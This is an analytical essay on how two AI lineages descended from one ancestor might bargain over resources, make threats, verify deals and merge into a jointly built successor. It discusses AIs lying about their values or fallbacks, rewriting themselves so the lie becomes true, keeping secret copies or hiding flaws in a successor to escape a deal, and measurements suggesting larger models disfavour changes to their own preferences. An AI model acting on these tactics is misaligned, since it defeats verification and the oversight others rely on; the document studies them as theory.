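The only rule that meets all four conditions picks the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that replacing the first condition with a requirement that each party gain from the deal yields the same rule.

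In the original dispute, the rule maximizes

(A's units − 48) × (B's units − 32)

The answer is 58 for A and 42 for B. Each gains 10, so the product of their gains is 100. A 60-40 split gives 12 × 8 = 96, and an even split gives 2 × 18 = 36. If A multiplied all its utilities by ten, every product would be ten times as large, and the same split would still have the largest. The parties therefore don't need the common scale that a weighted average requires.

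A's strength affects this result only through the disagreement point. A successor would accept 58-42 only if the bargaining weights were equal, so A's advantage does not come from its weight. The advantage shrinks as war becomes more destructive. If war destroyed almost nothing, A would get nearly 60 units, which matches its odds of winning. If war destroyed everything, both sides would have a fallback of zero and split the units evenly.

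### Rival rules, and parties that disagree about them

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces one of Nash's four conditions, the one about removing options. Roughly, the new condition is that a party never loses when the options improve in its favor. The resulting rule finds the most each party could gain without making the other prefer war, then gives each the same fraction of its own maximum gain.

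In the original dispute, each side could gain at most 20, so each gets half of that and the split is still 58-42. With the joint project, which yields 0.8 per unit to both parties, the rules give different results. A could then get at most 92 without driving B to war, and B could get at most 88 without driving A to war. The table adds two rules that Anbarci and colleagues study. One gives both parties equal gains over the disagreement point, and the other makes both give up the same amount from their maximum. Unlike the other two rules, these require measuring both parties' payoffs on a common scale.

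| Rule | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 80 | 80 |
| Equal sacrifice from the maximum | 80.8 | 76.8 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 81.4 | 74.5 |
| Equal gains | 83.2 | 67.2 |

Under Nash's rule, the successor spends everything on the joint project. Under the other rules, it moves a few units to A's own project, because A would otherwise gain less than B by each rule's measure.

All four outcomes are far better for both parties than war, but A and B could still fail to agree on one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* warns that AIs trained separately may follow incompatible norms for solving bargaining problems. If A insists on the 81.4 that it gets under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and B insists on the 80 that it gets under Nash's, no use of the 100 units will satisfy both. Two lineages may have inherited the same rule from their ancestor, which would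 help. But each has a motive to find good arguments for the rule that favors it, and has the opportunity to do so as it drifts. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) describe the same danger for AIs in general. Each may play for the outcome that is slightly better for itself, and together they may reach one that is good for neither. Conitzer and Oesterheld call choosing among possible outcomes an important and understudied problem.

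### Threats that nobody carries out

Every rule in the table uses the disagreement point, so a party can improve its share by making disagreement worse for the other side. Suppose B builds a weapon that would destroy half of whatever A wins. War is then worth 24 to A but still 32 to B, because the weapon doesn't help B win. Peace now saves 44 units instead of 20, and an equal split of the savings gives A 46 and B 54. B never fires the weapon, but it gains 12 units and gets more than A, the stronger party.

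Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cases like this, in which the parties first choose their threats and then bargain. But a party may not want to carry out its threat once the talks have failed. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give Nash's solution a firmer basis and extend it to parties who deal repeatedly and can sign contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in Nash's single encounter. If AIs can bind themselves to keep promises, they can presumably also bind themselves to carry out threats.

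A could build the same kind of weapon. The Nash split then depends on who is armed:

| | B unarmed | B armed |
|---|---|---|
| A unarmed | A 58, B 42 | A 46, B 54 |
| A armed | A 66, B 34 | A 54, B 46 |

A gains 8 by arming whatever B does, and B gains 12 whatever A does. If each weapon uses up 6 units of its builder's other resources, both will arm. After subtracting those units, A has 48, the same amount it originally expected from war, and B has 40. Both are worse off than if neither had armed.

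Two AIs that can predict a war well enough to avoid fighting it might also avoid the arms race. They would foresee that arming would leave A with 48 and B with 40, treat those numbers as their disagreement point, and split the 12 units they save by not arming. A would get 54 and B 46, the same division as if both had armed. But this works only if they reach a binding deal before either starts to arm, and each would still have an incentive to look more dangerous than it is.

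Anbarci and colleagues ask whether a better bargaining rule would reduce arming. In their model, each side divides its workforce between making guns and producing goods. Guns determine each side's chance of winning the disputed land, which the two sides then divide by a rule they both know in advance. When the sides are identical, both do best under equal sacrifice, worst under equal gains, and in between under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. Under equal gains, one side's guns shrink the surplus for both sides but increase only that side's claim. Under equal sacrifice, guns help their owner only indirectly, by reducing the most that the opponent could hope for, and they directly reduce what their owner could hope for. The ranking may not hold when the two sides are very different or the land matters little.

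The same researchers left out Nash's rule because it was hard to analyze, but in their simulations it behaved most like Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. A later paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, includes Nash's rule and finds that it always leads to some arming. If the two sides have enough to gain from trading with each other, at least one of the other rules can support peace with no arming.

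This suggests that A and B should agree on a bargaining rule before they build weapons, while each is unsure which rule will favor it. Agreeing early wouldn't help in the original dispute, though, because all four rules give the same answer there whether or not anyone is armed.

### Telling bargaining from extortion

A might refuse to take B's weapon into account, on the grounds that B would gain nothing by firing it. A could follow a policy of ignoring any threat that the other party wouldn't want to carry out for its own sake. A's readiness to fight would still count under this policy, because A fights to win resources.

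Under this policy, if B took even slight pleasure in firing the weapon, A would have to count the threat in full, and B's share would jump from 42 to 54. This has the awkward effect of giving B a reason to start enjoying destruction.

The policy also doesn't identify who is making the threat. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Each most wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. Either driver can call the other's refusal to swerve a threat, and refuse to give in on the grounds that doing so encourages threats. If both drivers reason this way, they crash.

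The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a softer policy, which is to accept an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. If A considers 42 units fair for B and B demands 54, A accepts with probability 0.45 and otherwise fights. B then expects 0.45 × 54 + 0.55 × 32 = 41.9 units, slightly less than it would get by asking for 42. The policy deters B if B knows about it and cares only about how much B itself gets. If B sincerely believes that 54 is fair and won't settle for less, they fight more than half the time, and A expects only about 34 units.

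Other proposals change the bargaining rule itself. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, explains that several standard solutions amount to contests in which each side tries to maximize the gap between its own payoff and its opponent's, so hurting the opponent is as useful as helping oneself. Diffractor later proposed a replacement, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"). In its simplest case, one party can act and the other can only pay. The payer works out what the actor could get by pursuing its own interests, and offers a cent more than that for doing what is best for the two of them together. When both parties can act, the ROSE value averages over who makes the first offer.

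Diffractor proved that the ROSE value doesn't change if every player receives buttons that destroy other players' utility without reducing their own, provided that a button does the same damage whatever else happens. When the parties are only dividing something, the disagreement point affects the ROSE value only by limiting how much each can demand before the other walks away. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and both expect nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's rule and the ROSE value both split the units 50-50. Now B acquires a weapon that would destroy 60 units of A's other property if the talks fail. Nash's rule gives A 20 and B 80. The ROSE value still gives each of them 50, because the most B can demand is still all 100 units.

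The ROSE value doesn't protect A from the weapon in the running example. The weapon lowers what A expects from war from 48 to 24, so B can demand more before A prefers to fight, and the ROSE value gives 46-54, just as Nash's rule does. The problem is that the weapon is a conditional threat, which does damage only if A refuses to settle. Diffractor acknowledged that conditional threats still benefit the threatener, though in proportion to what it stands to gain and not to the harm it could do. A single dispute can also have several ROSE solutions, so the parties might have to bargain over which to use. Diffractor has since reported a version that resists conditional threats, but much of it still needs checking.

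### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to assume that parties will make threats and incompatible demands, and to make the resulting failures less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, illustrates this with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each country lets a commission it trusts decide what to do. If both commissions send an army to claim the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

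The countries can't easily agree on a division, because neither knows what its commission would otherwise have achieved. But they can jointly instruct their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash of unarmed claims as though it were as bad as war. The commissions then face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands, but nobody dies if those demands clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that every party is certain to do at least as well as it would have otherwise. This certainty depends on assuming that the commissions play two games with the same structure in the same way.

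A and B could use a simulated war, one of the examples given by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AIs. They bargain as they would have anyway, but if the talks fail, they simulate the war and give the winner everything. Nothing is destroyed, so failure is worth 60 to A and 40 to B instead of 48 and 32. They have to honor the result, but they don't need to agree on what is fair.

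In another of the Center's examples, two AIs bargain over the values of a successor. One demands half of the successor's values. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get them. Each could keep its demand but add a clause under which they fight for control without the device if their demands clash. The clause applies only if both AIs add one. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) call this renegotiation in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Under certain assumptions about the AIs' beliefs, each AI prefers to take part, and neither ends up worse off than if it had given in completely.

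A third method is a surrogate goal. A builds a negotiator that also cares about something A doesn't value, such as the survival of a useless archive. The negotiator gives in to threats against the archive as readily as to threats against A's project. If threatening the archive is slightly easier or more effective, B will threaten it instead of the project. If B then carries out the threat, A loses nothing it cares about.

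These methods deliberately leave bargaining power where it was, so A gets no better deal and B's weapon still gets B 54 units. They may also encourage bolder demands, since failure now does less harm. In the simulated war, A and B have to bargain as if failure still meant 48 and 32, and each will want proof that the other is doing so.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest a way to keep failed talks bad for both sides without wasting anything. A and B agree never to fight. If the talks fail, each takes what a war would have left it on average, 80 units in total, and the other 20 go to an outsider who bought the right to them in advance. An outsider who thinks the talks have a 30 percent chance of failing might pay 6 units for that right. A and B each keep 3 of those however the talks turn out, and have the same reasons to compromise as before. The outsider must have no influence over the talks,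 and A and B must not learn the price until the talks are over, because they could infer from it how likely the outsider thought failure was.

Choosing among the available improvements is also a bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games, 50,000 for each of seven sizes. Allowing the players to pay each other made safe improvements much more common. It also tended to make choosing between them harder, because the players could redistribute the gains in many ways.

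Timing may be the greatest practical risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each build a successor committed to demanding 60 percent of a disputed resource. If each takes a while to verify what the other has done, both may commit before noticing the conflict. An AI that commits early without allowing exceptions might be unable to adopt a safe improvement later, even if both sides wanted one.

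### Lying about fallbacks and values

So far we have assumed that A and B know each other's utilities and prospects. If they don't, each has reasons to lie about its own. B could claim that war is worth 40 to it instead of 32. If A believed this, the Nash split would move from 58-42 to 54-46, so B would gain half the amount by which it overstated its fallback. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that players of Chicken face the same temptation. Each may claim to expect the other to swerve, whatever it really believes, which makes it hard to agree on what would have happened without a deal.

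A lineage can gain even more by lying about its values. Suppose that B's true utility is the square root of the number of units it gets. B then dislikes gambles, and a war that it has a 40 percent chance of winning is worth only as much to it as about 13 guaranteed units. If A knows this, Nash's rule gives B only 30.5 units. B would get 42 by convincing A that it values every unit equally.

One rule removes part of the incentive to lie. The parties toss a coin, and the winner gets its favorite deal among those that leave the other no worse off than war. A party can only hurt itself by misdescribing its favorite, though it can still exaggerate what it expects from war. The rule can also leave both parties worse off than a compromise would. With the joint project, A's favorite deal gives A 92 and B 32, and B's favorite gives A 48 and B 88. The coin toss therefore gives A an average of 70 and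 B an average of 60, when both could have had 80.

An AI that can rewrite itself can make the lie true, which human negotiators mostly can't do. Before the talks, B could change its utility function so that it really did value every unit equally. A would then find nothing false, however closely it inspected B. The extra 11.5 units would be a gain by B's original values, but if the talks failed, B would be left willing to take gambles it used to avoid.

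Common ancestry gives A some protection, because old copies of B would show what B valued earlier, and a sudden change just before the talks would look suspicious. A and B could also agree to bargain using the values each held before the dispute began. But then a lineage that had drifted for innocent reasons would be negotiating for goals it no longer had.

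## How the parties could verify a deal and make it binding

An AI that can rewrite itself before the talks can also rewrite itself afterward, so A and B need more than each other's promises. Each needs to know what program the other is running, or what program their shared successor will run. Sending source code (the text of a program) is easy, but showing that it matches the program actually running is much harder.

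### Rebuilding an AI under joint observation

Tim Freeman, who took part in the same online discussions as Dai, proposed a way around this. Suppose A wants to prove to B that it runs a certain program. A and B together build a new machine to replace A, and both watch to make sure that it runs that program. A then gives the new machine everything it owns and shuts down. Because B watched the construction, it knows which program the new machine runs and doesn't need to inspect A.

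In 2009 Dai pointed out that a small change turns this procedure into a merger. If B also hands over its resources and shuts down, a single machine controls everything and runs a program that both parties chose. This is secure joint construction, and it has four steps:

1. A and B exchange proposals until they agree on the successor's program.
2. They build the successor together, each checking that it will run that program.
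3. Each transfers its resources to the successor.
4. A and B shut down.

Dai was open about assuming that the necessary technology exists.

Dai proposed programming the successor to protect whichever party transfers its resources first from exploitation by the other. The successor carries out the compromise only if both parties transfer. If only one does, the successor acts exactly as that party would have acted.

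Suppose A and B have agreed on 58 units for A's project and 42 for B's. A transfers first, and B then refuses to transfer. The successor fights B just as A would have, so A can still expect 48 units and has lost nothing by going first. B can expect 32 units, 10 fewer than it would have got by transferring.

This works only if A's assets are as useful to the successor as they were to A, and some may not be. For example, a power company's contract with A might not oblige it to supply anyone else. Distance is another obstacle, since joint observation would take a lot of resources or be impossible for AIs as far apart as Alexander's two superintelligences.

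Freeman's original version, in which each AI gets a rebuilt replacement, makes the timing harder. Neither replacement can safely commit to cooperating until it has seen the other. One critic compared this to two people on the phone who agree to hang up on the count of three. The critic proposed that each replacement differ from the original only in a promise that takes effect once the other party has been through the same process.

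### Resources that a party keeps back

A can watch the construction and still not know what B has elsewhere. A participant in the online discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?* pointed out that B could prove it is running a certain program, for example by letting A audit its logs at any time, but that this wouldn't prove B is running nothing else. B could hand over every computer A knows about and keep a copy of itself on one A doesn't know about.

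The same participant suggested keeping B's computers fully occupied so that B has no computing power left for cheating. If A knows that the agreed program needs 70 percent of B's computing power, it can use up the other 30 percent by demanding a steady supply of answers to puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Another participant replied that B might have found a faster way to do the required work, which would leave it with spare capacity. A also has to know how much computing power B has.

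Others in the discussion preferred to build a successor at a neutral site that both parties could observe closely. A skeptic answered that either party could still build a second successor in secret or only pretend to shut down, so trusting the successor was the original problem in another form. The two problems are not quite the same, because a new machine should be easier to inspect than an AI that is already running, as Dai argued. But the skeptic is right that A can't learn what happens elsewhere by watching the site.

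Whether B would gain by keeping a secret copy depends partly on the successor's instructions. Suppose the secret copy attacks after the merger is complete, and the fighting destroys 20 units as before. If the successor wins, it might still spend 42 percent of the remaining 80 units on B's project. B would then lose little from a failed attack, so attacking is worthwhile if its chance of success is more than 18 percent. If A and B had instead told the successor to spend nothing on the project of a party that attacked it, B would need a chance of more than 52.5 percent.

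### Merging compared with reading each other's programs

Many of Dai's intended readers had been studying a different assumption, that AIs could learn each other's source code. Dai conjectured that this would let AIs enforce exactly the same agreements as merging would. AIs that knew each other's programs would probably all adopt the same decision procedure, and several machines running one procedure can be regarded as a single machine spread over several places.

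Participants in the 2009 discussion made the conjecture precise by defining two games. Both start from an ordinary game G in which two players each choose a move.

- In G_M (M for "merge"), each player submits a joint plan, which specifies a move for both players, and a fallback move for itself. If the joint plans match, the players carry them out. If not, each makes its fallback move.
- In G_S (S for "source"), each player submits a program. Each program receives the other program as its input and has to output a move in G.

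Let G be the decision about the joint project, in which A controls 60 units and B controls 40. In G_M, both can submit a plan to spend all their units on the joint project if their plans match, and on their own projects if they don't. If both submit this plan, each gets 80. If A submits a different plan, B spends its 40 units on its own project, and A gets at most 60.

A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. Here it is 60 for A and 40 for B, because each can always fund its own project. The participants worked out that G_M and G_S have the same stable outcomes, meaning those that neither player can improve for itself by changing only its own submission. No stable outcome gives a player less than its security level, because that player would switch to the moves that guarantee more. Any outcome that gives both players at least that much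 can be stable, because they can make it their joint plan and each choose a fallback that holds the other to its security level.

The full result requires correlated play, in which the players base their moves on a shared random draw. Suppose A and B are again disputing an indivisible data center worth 100 units. Each can claim it or leave it. If both claim it, they fight, which is worth 48 to A and 32 to B. If both leave it, neither gets anything. A shared draw that awards it to A with probability 0.58 and to B otherwise is worth 58 to A and 42 to B on average. If they made separate draws with those odds, they would sometimes both claim the data center or both leave it. A would average about 45 and B about 25, so both would do worse than by fighting.

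The first version of G_M didn't allow correlated play, so the participants changed it to let a joint plan include a shared draw. In G_S the programs can make the draw themselves. Each player picks a number from 0 to 99 at random and puts it in its program. The programs add the two numbers, subtract 100 if the total is 100 or more, and give the data center to A if the result is below 58. As long as B picks at random, every result is equally likely, so A can't improve its odds by choosing a particular number. Dai noticed that this method fails if the players don't submit their programs at the same moment, because the second player could choose a winning number. The players would need a cryptographic method to prevent this, whereas a merged successor could make the draw on its own.

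Two separate machines also have to agree on whether they have a deal. B could submit an honest program and then interfere with the messages that reach it. A's program would cooperate, but B's program would receive a garbled version of A's program and treat A as a cheat. A couldn't detect this by inspecting B's program. One proposed fix is for the two programs to exchange a long series of random ones and zeros over a channel that the players can cut but can't read or alter. Each program cooperates only after it has received a certain number of ones. To cheat, B would have to cut the channel just when one program had received enough and the other hadn't, and the chance of guessing that moment shrinks as the required number grows. Dai thought a merger had the advantage of avoiding such problems.

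### Programs that cooperate with one another

Game theorists call a stable pair of programs in a game like G_S a program equilibrium, a term from a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. The simplest example, as Conitzer and Oesterheld explain, is a program that cooperates only if the other player's program is identical to it. If A and B both submit this program, they both fund the joint project and get 80 each. If A changes a single character, the programs no longer match and both lineages fund their own projects.

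Conitzer and Oesterheld consider a test for identical code too fragile to be of much practical use, because AIs with different jobs will have different code. Lineages A and B would have passed the test on the day someone copied their ancestor, but they fail it now because they have drifted apart. They could still submit two identical small programs to act for them, if each lineage could prove it would abide by the result.

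A sturdier program cooperates outright 1 percent of the time and otherwise simulates the other player's program and copies its choice. Two such programs would simulate each other forever without that 1 percent chance. The chain of simulations instead ends after about a hundred levels on average, when one program cooperates outright and every program above it copies that choice.

Programs can also look for proofs about each other. In *AI cooperation in practice*, Cousin it works through a case in which two programs each search all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that both will make the same choice. Each program cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. It isn't obvious that such a proof exists, because each program's choice depends on the other's search.

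The argument relies on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove, about some statement, "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs make the same choice. If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, so the statement will be true. Anyone can confirm this by reading the two programs. A version of the theorem that allows for limits on length then implies that the statement does have a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate. They needn't be identical, or even use the same proof system. Against a program that always defects, the search finds no proof and the searching program defects too.

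Searching every proof up to a useful length would take an enormous amount of computing. A commenter on cousin_it's post suggested that the programs hand each other their proofs, so that each would only have to check one.

The same logic can produce the opposite result. A program could instead cooperate unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous. If there were a short proof that both defect, both would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, present a series of counterintuitive results about programs that read each other, along with ten open problems. They argue that game theory is still poorly equipped to predict what such programs will do, even in a single game.

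*Joey Marcellino's Shortform* makes the more basic objection that a superintelligence's "source code" is likely to be a neural network, and that proving anything useful about one may take more computing power than anybody has. A reader replied that this might not be true of superintelligences that had improved themselves many times. But Marcellino's assumption seems safer for lineages descended from today's models.

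### Experiments with readable programs

Before language models, programs were bad at understanding each other. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that in a 2013 tournament where each program received its opponent's code, the top three finishers ignored the code and played at random. More recent work replaces proof with a language model's judgment. For example, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs.

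*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how good that judgment is. Twelve models read the code of 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with comments removed and the names of the strategies disguised, and 84 percent of the time with every name in the code scrambled. Much stronger models now exist, but A and B would also face a harder task, because nobody wrote the test programs to fool a reader.

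In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each of ten runs had ten stages, and before every stage the players could read the program their opponent had used in the last one. The new programs could also read each other while playing. Some players were told only to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group was allowed to deceive. This third group did not do much better than its opponents. Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage, and later relied more on how the opponent had behaved.

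Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative players or the deceivers could take over the population. In a more complicated game where players collect coins on a grid, the players that only maximized their score displaced both. Being able to read each other's programs evidently doesn't guarantee cooperation.

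Glass had players submit their strategies in plain language instead of code. One player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum of money with the other or keep all of it. Glass entered nine strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 apply each one to the other eight and to itself. The winning strategy was to share with another player if and only if that player would share too. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping the money came last. With 60 units at stake, receiving a share was worth about five times what giving one cost, so a player lost far more when others misread its strategy than when it misread theirs.

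Two of Glass's well-meaning strategies punished each other. One refused to share with anyone who was generous to exploiters, and the other refused to share with anyone who would take from an unconditionally generous player. Similarly, A and B could read each other perfectly and still disagree about what counts as bad behavior.

Both experiments ensured that the player used the program or strategy shown. Freeman's procedure exists because A and B can't assume this.

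### Replacing each side in stages

The staged replacement in *AI 2027* is meant to deter either side from breaking the deal. A side that breaks it when 30 percent of its machines already run the successor has to fight those machines as well as all of its opponent's.

Suppose, for example, that A starts with 60 units of fighting strength and B with 40, and that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total. Machines running the successor are as strong as the ones they replace, and they fight whichever side breaks the deal. War destroys 20 units, and the winner spends what is left on its own goals, with nothing for the side that broke the deal.

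| Share of each side's machines replaced | Value to A of breaking the deal | Value to B of breaking the deal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 32 |
| 30% | 33.6 | 22.4 |
| 60% | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| 90% | 4.8 | 3.2 |

Keeping the deal is worth 58 to A and 42 to B throughout, so the temptation to break it shrinks with every batch.

The method also makes going first safer. In ordinary disarmament, as Conitzer and Oesterheld describe it, each side must verify the other's last step before taking its own, and the steps must never give either side a reason to stop. If A scrapped 30 percent of its machines before B scrapped any, B's chance of winning a war would rise from 40 to 49 percent. If A instead converts those machines to run the successor, they will fight B if B attacks, so B's chance stays at 40 percent.

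Staged replacement also offers some protection against a sudden shift in power. Suppose A finishes a new version of itself halfway through the replacement. If no machines had been replaced, this version would have raised A's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.9. But A can run it on only half its machines, and the other half would fight against it. A's chance of winning is then 0.72, which makes war worth 57.6 units, slightly less than the 58 it gets from the deal. If the new version had been ready any earlier, A would have done better to attack.

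A difference in ability is more dangerous when it affects the design of the successor. If A can hide a flaw in the design that B can't find, as Gatlen fears, the converted machines secretly work for A. After 30 percent of the machines have been replaced, A effectively controls 72 percent of the total strength. A doesn't need to attack, because it will control everything once the replacement is complete. Replacing machines in stages therefore doesn't protect B from a rigged successor, although it does protect B if A breaks its promise.

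*AI 2027* also addresses hidden data centers. Once most of a country's machines run the successor, the treaty binds them to find and expose any that don't. In the example above, B's secret copy needed an 18 percent chance of beating the successor. Against the successor's 100 units of strength, B would need about 22 hidden units, more than half of what it had declared. If the successor cuts off the project of any party that attacks it, B would need more than 110, which exceeds what both sides had declared together. Hiding that much would be hard. But these figures assume that strength depends on the number of machines, and a small hidden laboratory that discovered a new weapon could be far more dangerous than its size suggests.

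### What machine-checked proofs can establish

A and B could use formal verification to check part of the successor's design. This means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, in a form a computer can check step by step. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

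Such proofs suit parties that don't trust each other, because B can check A's proof with its own software. This could remove some of the disadvantage of being the less capable party, since B would need to understand what A had proved but not how A proved it.

But a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether programs finish without crashing or misusing memory, for 239 specified starting points in the libraries and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. They also describe a mathematical model of a processor and operating system. A physical chip could differ from that model, so A and B would still have to watch the hardware being built.

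For a merger, the most useful proofs might concern the ordinary software around the successor's neural network. A and B could try to prove that the successor loads only the file they both approved, or that it follows the compromise only after both have transferred their resources. These properties are easy to state precisely. To prove that the successor values B's project as much as they agreed, someone would first have to define that in terms of the network's parameters. A program could satisfy every property on Anthropic's list and still spend all 100 units on A's project.

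A and B could get around this by proving something about resources instead of values, for example that the successor never assigns fewer than 42 units to an account reserved for B's project. But some AI still has to decide how to spend the account. If that AI is a copy of B, the arrangement is a partition. If it is the successor, B needs to know that the successor understands the project and cares about it. A proof about crashes can't show whether anyone could determine that by examining a neural network.

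### Racing to commit first

A party that can prove what program it runs can also make more credible threats. Suppose A rewrites itself so that it will fight unless it gets at least 67 of the 100 units, and proves this to B. War is worth 32 to B, so B does better to accept the remaining 33. B could do the same to A by committing to fight unless it gets at least 51, which would leave A with 49, one more than the 48 it expects from war.

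| | B makes no commitment | B commits to demanding 51 |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no commitment | A 58, B 42 | A 49, B 51 |
| A commits to demanding 67 | A 67, B 33 | A 48, B 32 |

The negotiation is a game of Chicken in which the first party to commit gains the advantage, so each has a reason to commit before it has studied the other. Building a successor under joint observation takes longer than committing, so one party might commit while the other is still checking the plans.

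A participant in the 2009 discussions concluded that AIs should be able to prove their programs to each other only by mutual consent. They imagined a trusted device that takes a program from each party and confirms a match only if the two programs are identical and are the one A is running. A could still commit to demanding 67 and hope that B guesses this, but it couldn't prove the commitment to B unless B submitted the same program, which B has no reason to do.

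Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing unfair demands could also deter A, but only if B could prove that it had adopted the policy, because B would benefit from claiming to have adopted it even if it hadn't.

Conditional commitments are less dangerous. A could bind itself to fund the joint project if B binds itself to do the same, and it would lose nothing if B refused. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that such commitments can make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma. But they require the parties to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and the parties may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

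An arbiter that wanted to protect B from a threat by A would have to bind itself before A did. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) analyzes a game in which one player threatens a second. If a third player can commit before either of them, it can defeat the threat by promising to respond. If it has to commit later, the second player can't count on its help and gives in.

Lineages with a common ancestor, unlike unrelated AIs, could both inherit a rule against making unilateral demands. A developer, or the ancestor itself, could build in the rule before anyone copies the ancestor, when there are no separate parties and nobody has an advantage to seize. Later training could erode the rule as easily as it changes other values, so A and B would each have to check that the other still followed it.

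## Whether the values of neural networks can be read out and combined

To check for such a rule, each lineage would have to examine the other's neural network, but a network's rules and goals are not written out in code. This is a problem for the merging view as a whole, because the usual proposal is to average two utility functions and present AIs have no explicit utility function. Dai conceded in 2023 that if future AIs lack one too, the proposal is not much better than saying that humans could merge their utility functions.

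### Dai's answers

Dai saw two ways to extend the argument. First, AIs that keep improving themselves may end up with a utility function, or some other stable and explicit record of their values. Such a record would make an AI harder to manipulate, less prone to drift and better at coordinating. This may be right, but it doesn't help A and B yet. They drifted apart because nothing held their values fixed.

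Second, AIs could merge without utility functions by negotiating and building a successor with compromise values. Dai suggested that the nearest human equivalent may be having and raising children together, and thought AIs would probably find their version much easier, less resource-intensive and more effective.

Dai worried that both routes favor AIs with simple values. If A wants only paperclips, it can state its whole goal in a sentence, but if B wants people to flourish, it may need years to work out what that means, and any description it brings to the negotiation will leave something out. AIs with simple goals could merge early and gain whatever advantage merging brings, while an AI that had learned human values was still trying to describe them.

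In another exchange, Dai had proposed that each AI isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes, and that the two then optimize for a weighted average of those parts' outputs. They wouldn't have to write down either utility function, though they would probably have to look inside the networks to settle the bargaining weights. Gatlen doubts that anyone could separate a model's values from the rest of its network so cleanly. Dai answered this kind of doubt by saying that AIs with separable values might be nearly as intelligent as AIs without them, and would outcompete them because they could merge.

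### Measured preferences of language models

Researchers can already test whether a language model's choices are consistent enough to be worth averaging. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, and asked each model which it would prefer. They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers.

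Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the fitted utility of an outcome is a bell curve with a mean and a variance. The probability that the model picks x over y is

Φ((mean of x − mean of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time.

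Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Their utilities for gambles were close to the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When they answered open-ended questions, they chose their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

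Larger models had more similar utilities than smaller ones, perhaps because they learned from overlapping data, so even unrelated AIs may agree on many things. But larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, which suggests that they might resist a merger that changed what they most cared about.

The sizes of these utilities are less reliable than their order. The online discussion *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* raises the worry that a model may answer according to which news it would rather hear, not which outcome it would bring about. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist reran some questions about saving people from terminal illness. With the original wording, GPT-4o valued one atheist's life as much as 5.9 Christian lives, but the ratio fell to 1.4 when each option also stated who would die. Mazeika replied that the questions were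 meant to compare states of the world, but agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. Giving the models time to reason also brought such ratios closer to 1.

A weighted average depends on these sizes. If rewording a question can change how much B values something by a factor of four, agreeing on weights of 0.6 and 0.4 does little to determine the result.

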